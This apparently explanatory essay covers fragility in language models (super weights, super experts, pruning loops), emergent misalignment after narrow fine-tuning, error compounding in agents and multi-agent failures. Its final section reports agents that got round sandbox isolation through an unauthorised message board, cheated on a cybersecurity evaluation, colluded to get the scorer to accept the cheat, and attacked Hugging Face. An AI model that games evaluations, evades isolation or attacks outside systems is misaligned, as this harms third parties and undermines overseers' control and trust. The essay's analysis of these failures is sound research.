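Developers often save memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantization. Unlike deletion, this changes nearly every weight a little. Gromov and colleagues rounded the weights of their models to 4 bits, or 16 possible values, before healing them. MMLU scores stayed high even though the models had lost both precision and many of their layers. Because the experiment combined rounding with layer removal, it doesn't show how rounding alone affects scores.

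Simple rounding works badly when a few numbers are extremely large. If all the values in a group lie between −1 and 1, 16 evenly spaced levels are about 0.13 apart. If one value is 100, the levels have to stretch from −1 to 100, so they are almost 7 apart, and every ordinary value rounds to the same level. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that storing a handful of extreme numbers separately and precisely largely avoids this problem. Simple rounding of a model's internal signals then became competitive with SmoothQuant, an established method. A language model can therefore tolerate small errors in billions of numbers, as long as a few others are nearly exact.

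### One weight among billions

Yu and colleagues showed how important those few numbers are by deleting them. In Llama-7B, setting one particular weight, which they called a "super weight", to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%, not far above guessing, and the model began to write gibberish. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, accuracy was still 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.1. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the most in any model was six.

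In Llama-7B, the super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies a number that is already large. The enormous result passes through the rest of the network along the residual connections, keeping the same size and position whatever the input text. Deleting the weight reduces this result by about 75% and shifts the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

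Yu and colleagues then put the enormous number back but left the super weight at zero. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. The exact percentage is doubtful, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

Residual connections seem to help produce both results. They let a model work without most of its middle layers, but they also carry a single number from an early layer to every later layer at full strength. This is an example of the robust-yet-fragile pattern that Doyle and Csete described in engineered and living systems.

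In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in five models whose super weights Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, which greatly understates the damage.

Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights of the relevant type in five other models, found almost no effect, and concluded that the fragility is not universal. But they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for extreme values in the signals. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a large weight can usually be deleted with little effect, so the five models may well have super weights that the search missed.

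### Three experts out of 6,144

DeepSeek-V4, which has a router and experts, is a mixture-of-experts model. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a few experts in other models of this kind are as critical as super weights. They compared removing these "super experts" with removing the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table shows their results beside the one for Llama-7B. The tests differ between some rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

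| Model | Critical parts removed | Average score before | After removing them | After removing other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 weight of about 7 billion | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 expert of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
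| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Su and colleagues also removed random experts from the same layers as the super experts, again with almost no effect. A super expert's position in the network therefore doesn't explain why removing it is so harmful.

In their proposed explanation, the router sends the first token of the text strongly to the super experts, which produce extreme values that residual connections carry forward. In the attention layers, later tokens then direct most of their attention to this first token, called an attention sink, even when it has little meaning. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from the Qwen model, attention to the sink fell by around 90% in most layers.

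In standard attention, the shares of attention that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to 1, so an attention head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. A common explanation for the sink is that a meaningless token is a harmless place to put that attention. If that is right, this hard constraint on interaction has made the network more fragile, by encouraging a workaround that the whole network now depends on.

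A different constraint, limiting the weights, might remove the fragility. In Newhouse and colleagues' work, such limits kept the largest internal values far smaller than in the standard design. Deleting single weights from models with and without these limits would show whether limiting extreme values also stops the network from depending on a few of them. Su and colleagues plan to study how super experts form during training, aiming to make experts less unequal.

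Random damage is a poor way to look for such weaknesses. If three experts out of 6,144 are critical, removing three at random has only about one chance in 680 of hitting any of them. A researcher could run dozens of random trials, find the model unharmed every time, and wrongly conclude that it has no weak points. The trials also would not show why the model survived, since constraint and redundancy both predict that it would.

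### Long reasoning and short answers

The Qwen model lost about a fifth of its average score when answering directly but almost all of it when it reasoned at length first. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because many of the direct-answer questions were multiple choice, while most of the long-reasoning questions were hard problems for which the model had to produce the answer itself. The model's direct-answer score on school mathematics, which also requires a written answer, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%.

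A more specific reason may be that the damaged model can no longer write a long text of its own, even though it can still predict the next token of someone else's text fairly well. On nearly every problem in one mathematics test, it repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing should give about 25%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer. Yet its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2.

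*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) finds that pruned models often get stuck repeating words or phrases, and that these loops usually begin suddenly. Replacing a few tokens at the start of a loop often prevents it. Brief retraining after pruning restores some of the lost knowledge but does not reliably stop the repetition. Sudden loops could explain why damaging a model harms long answers more than short ones. If a damaged model has a 0.1% chance of entering a permanent loop at each token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of finishing normally, while one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance.

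However, longer output does not always increase the harm. Gromov and colleagues also asked pruned versions of Llama-2-70B to reason before answering each MMLU question. These scores also stayed fairly flat over a wide range of pruning, so errors did not seem to build up as the model wrote. This is a cleaner comparison than the one for Qwen because the subject matter stayed the same, but the reasoning was probably much shorter than the long chains that newer models write. The intact model also scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly. PIP likewise reports that its pruned models wrote long passages about as well as the originals.

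Long reasoning therefore seems to suffer more when the damage makes the model likely to loop, as removing super experts does. These experiments only removed parts of models, so they don't show whether rounding to lower precision has the same effect.

### Retraining a few weights

Training only a model's largest weights can be a poor way to teach it something new, even though super weights matter so much. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of OLMo-1B's largest weights and left the rest fixed, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, though the researchers ran this comparison only once. The best result, 68.8%, came from a method that adjusts every weight in a matrix together through a small set of shared numbers.

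The researchers say the failure occurred because each important weight works in a fixed relation to the weights around it, and training it alone breaks that relation. Connections in the crab circuits likewise could vary widely only if they varied together. The size of the changes may also have contributed, since training the important weights directly changed them by about 8% on average, compared with 0.15% under a coordinated method. Most of the trained weights were also probably just large, because only nine weights in the model produced the biggest spikes in its signals on all 1,000 texts the researchers tried.

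### When a narrow lesson changes general conduct

A model that learns a new task well can also change its behaviour far outside that task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that this could happen when they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) on examples of a model giving users insecure code. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

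*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial data. It then tries to reverse the effect by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal signals while it writes. The pattern came from the original model and represented honesty.

| | Original model | After risky financial training | Steered, first method | Steered, second method |
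|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on a test of honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

Steering made the retrained model more honest than the original but removed only about 40–50% of the misaligned answers, so the training must have changed something besides honesty. Steering also doesn't change the weights, so the misalignment would presumably return when the steering stopped.

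These scores are a weaker guide to how much general ability survived, because a confused model could also give answers that look misaligned. The honesty test, MASK, provides partial evidence. It checks whether a model's statements match the beliefs it states in other circumstances. Adding one pattern to the retrained model's signals raised its score above the original model's, which would be unlikely if the training had destroyed its knowledge or made it incoherent. Apparently, the model kept much of its ability to answer honestly, and the training changed how it used that ability. Comparing the two models on mathematics and general knowledge would give more direct evidence.

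One narrow lesson shifted the models' answers on many subjects in the same direction. In Mikulik's terms, this looks more like a failure of aims, the kind that worried Wilson most, than a failure of competence. It also gives some support to the LessWrong reader who doubted that the errors of many weak constraints would be independent, though language models only partly resemble Loosemore's design.

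The leading explanation is that the model uses some of the same internal machinery for the fine-tuning examples and the unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal signals before and after narrow fine-tuning. The signals shifted in similar ways for prompts from the training examples and for questions that tested the model's wider conduct. The misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. Signals recorded before the fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards, so where misalignment spreads depends partly on the original model.

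Zhang and colleagues also changed the learning schedule for one set of training examples, to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no strong example, so the side effect probably didn't depend on one particular schedule.

These results favour the explanation that subjects are tightly coupled within the model, so changing the part that handles one subject also changes how the model handles others. A designer might try to limit the effects of training to one subject by training only the weights that other subjects do not use. But if subjects share most of their weights, there may be few such weights to train. The sharing is probably also useful, since it may explain why a model trained to be helpful on a limited set of examples is also helpful on questions outside that set.

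## Long tasks and groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file, and reads the result before choosing its next action. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and one uncorrected mistake may spoil everything that follows. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the first 100 steps all succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

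More generally, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%.

Error correction can bring the same gain without a better agent. Suppose a checker catches nine mistakes in ten and the agent redoes those steps. About one step in 1,000 still ends in a mistake, so the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The agent could instead do every step three times and take the majority answer, which would raise that chance to about 97% if its attempts fail independently. Voting doesn't help when the agent makes the same mistake each time.

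### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether steps are independent. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered directly, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

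The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. To test whether this was only because the text they had to read was getting longer, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Length alone made the smaller models somewhat less accurate, while very large ones were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was correct. But the more errors the record contained, the more new errors all of these models made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

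Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Deleting the earlier record reduced it, which comes close to the test that the strong claim needs. The model and the task stay the same, the experimenter cuts one path by which past outputs affect later ones, and accuracy holds up better. However, keeping a running total requires only one number from the past. An agent debugging a program has to remember what it has already tried, so cutting the same path could do more harm than good.

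Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Loosemore's prediction that a system would work for a while and then gradually stop working fits the models that answered directly, but not the ones that reasoned first.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a single mistake makes the total wrong, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Taking a majority vote among several attempts helped models only slightly. Addition is an unusually easy long task because a model can add the numbers in any order, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents.

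### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5),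 or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord thought the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error. The Opus 4.5 figures reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* are much harder to reconcile with his model, even though METR's estimates for Opus 4.5 are noisy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) also fits poorly with his model, which predicts that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons. The paper found that they were generally four to six times shorter.

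In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours. This is a poor case for testing Ord's model, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organisation's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis that adds a second number, *k*, for how the rate changes during a task. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a *k* below 1 means that the longer an agent has lasted, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this is good news for long tasks, because it would mean that agents become more stable as they work.

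### Easy tasks and hard ones

Variety among tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks, which are easy for it, and 30 minutes on the other half, which are hard. The failure rate is constant within every task. Across the whole set, however, the agent's 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 expected from a single constant failure rate. Many failures on short tasks come from the hard kind, while nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, so the failure rate seems to fall even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a task.

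METR's repeated runs show that tasks do vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, all six runs would agree on only about 3–7% of tasks of this length, but they agreed on about two-thirds. So a 50% horizon of two hours largely reflects which two-hour tasks a model can do, and much less the role of chance on each task.

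*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot prove that the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs can help. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours of work without failure at the same rate. The two short runs are harder if the rate falls during a task, since the agent has to get through the riskier first hour twice, and easier if the rate rises.

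Zhao found no model in METR's data for which this comparison clearly indicated a falling rate. It pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models in METR's older data set. Results from the newer data set are less clear. Three of five leading models showed a rise when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but none of ten models did in an analysis limited to tasks that METR had timed people doing.

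The method assumes the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from these data. Zhao also relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, so the results need independent confirmation. Even if they hold up, a rising rate could mean mistakes compound, or that a two-hour task is more than twice as difficult for an agent as a one-hour task. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, because several of these models reason before acting, and Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the reasoning models they tested for it. Testing the same task at several lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

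The difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise evenly with the time they take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. This matters for the comparison with Ord's model because the measured 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 falls inside that range. Since difficulty is almost flat there, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

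### Where nobody can mark the answer

METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

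The difference matters because an error has to be recognised before it can be corrected. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a poor choice of research question may look fine for months. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback. Most of METR's earlier tasks could be scored automatically, so long horizons on those tasks may partly reflect how easy it was to notice mistakes.

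Results from inside companies also suggest caution. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. The trend looks fairly solid for the tasks METR used. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that mistakes in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

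### Why groups of agents fail

Developers often divide a long task among several agents. For example, one writes code, another tests it, and a third decides when the work is finished. This can help correct errors, but it also adds links through which errors can spread.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how groups of AI agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of work from seven software frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks down the failures from an analysis of more than 200 records. About 42% involved how the task or the agents' roles were specified, 37% arose between agents, and 21% were failures to check the result.

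The categories do not cleanly separate failures caused by the arrangement from failures caused by the models. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version of the study, in which some agents ignored their instructions. That could be the fault of the model, the instructions or both. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix the problem, and Cemri and colleagues thought that better models would not be enough either.

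Some failures occur only because of a rule about how agents communicate. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a method in which a model has to name a team of agents in a fixed format before work starts. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes caused 57% of the failures on a mathematics test and 53% on a test of academic knowledge. In those cases, the group never reached a final answer. A strict interface can keep errors from passing between components, as Doyle and Csete's examples show, but only if the components can follow it.

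### Separate, supervised or talking freely

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compares several ways to connect agents. In an independent arrangement, agents work without communicating, and their results are combined at the end. In a centralized one, a coordinating agent divides up the task, monitors progress and exchanges findings with the others. In a decentralized one, the agents debate one another in rounds.

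*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' figures for how much two of these arrangements amplify errors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones. Kim and colleagues define two measures of amplification, one that compares error rates and one that estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* does not specify which measure the figures belong to. The first figure can mean 17 times as many wrong answers only if a single agent is wrong less than 6% of the time, since no group can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The figures suggest that supervision helps contain errors, but they do not measure how often either kind of group completes its task.

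The paper also offers a simple model of why supervision might help. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a task, each is wrong 5% of the time, and one wrong part spoils the whole. The group fails about 40% of the time with no checking, and about 12% of the time if a coordinator catches three errors in four. The paper compares the group with one agent doing one part, which makes the group look bad. One agent doing all ten parts at the same error rate would also fail about 40% of the time, so the harm in this model comes from the length of the task, and checking reduces it.

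A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim spreading through a group like an infection. If an agent passes the claim to each neighbour with strength *b* per round and agents recover from it at rate *r*, the claim initially spreads when *b*λ is greater than *r*. Here λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, measures how well connected the group is. Like May's threshold, this one depends on whether the influence of neighbours outweighs the tendency to return to normal.

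For ten agents, λ is 9 if everyone talks to everyone, 3 if nine agents talk only to a coordinator, and about 1.9 if they form a line and talk only to their neighbours. If *b* is 0.1, the recovery rate needed to stop the claim is 90% per round in the first group, 30% in the second and 19% in the third. By this calculation, a group with a coordinator should resist errors better than a fully connected one. But in the experiments, errors quickly reached almost everyone in both densely connected groups and groups built around a coordinator, and built up more slowly in decentralized groups. The spread of errors evidently depends on how readily agents believe one another as well as on who talks to whom.

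These results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on what the coordinator does. With the same connections between agents, a coordinator that checks each claim can stop an error before it reaches the final answer, while one that simply passes claims on spreads the error to every agent.

Free discussion can remove the disagreement that makes it useful to ask several agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents estimating a probability, in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they show that the failures happen but not which arrangement is safer.

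### Model or arrangement?

Changing the model and the arrangement separately would show which one causes a failure. Suppose a weaker model completes 60% of tasks alone and 45% in a group, while a stronger model completes 80% alone and 78% in the same group. Working in the group lowers the weaker model's completion rate by 15 percentage points and the stronger model's by only 2. A developer who tested only the weaker model would blame the arrangement for the drop, while one who tested both models only in the group would blame the weaker model for the difference between them. For a fair comparison, the single agent also needs the same tools and as much total computing time as the whole group.

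Self-conditioning is a mixed case even with only one agent, because the model tends to copy past mistakes but the software around it controls how much of the past it receives. Changing either the training or the software can reduce the problem. The format errors in AgentVerse are similar, because a more capable model might follow the format and a less strict program might accept small deviations from it.

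Suppressing the minority view is closer to a failure purely of how the agents interact, because at least one agent had the right answer. Having agents commit to their answers before any discussion would preserve the disagreement without making any agent more capable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it apart from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents nonetheless used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. They found a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

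noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring system worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's own technical report in August dates its discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. So for about a week after the attack ended, the people running the agents did not know that a supposedly separate set of components had become a group.

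The case is awkward for both sides of the original dispute. OpenAI had placed a firm limit on interaction, at least on paper, and the agents got around it. The LessWrong commenter on multiplying interactions feared this, since components can affect one another through channels that no designer planned. The case also resembles the Lake Peigneur accident that Perrow describes, where no rule limited a connection that nobody knew about. A defender of constraint can reply that the agents were never really isolated, so the incident shows what happens when a constraint fails but is little evidence about constraints that hold. That reply is fair, but it means designers have to verify isolation rather than assume it.

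The group also held together. Hundreds of agents kept up a common effort for days, which takes considerable competence. But their aims did not match those of the people who had set the test. In Mikulik's terms, this is a failure in which a more stable system does more damage.

One case can prove that such coordination is possible but, like Perrow's accidents, it cannot show how common it is. The figure of 700 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If most of the agents ran the same model and read the same messages, their decisions to join were far from independent, and one shared tendency could explain nearly all of those decisions.

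The case also does not show that the message board caused the attack. Some agents might have tried the same thing alone. If so, the fault lay mainly in the model or the evaluation, and the board only made the attempt larger. In their full report on the incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an attempt to understand the agents' behaviour during six days on OpenAI's premises, and noze adds that 7% of the records they examined were fake. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same model on the same test inside a secure simulation, giving only some agents access to a shared board.
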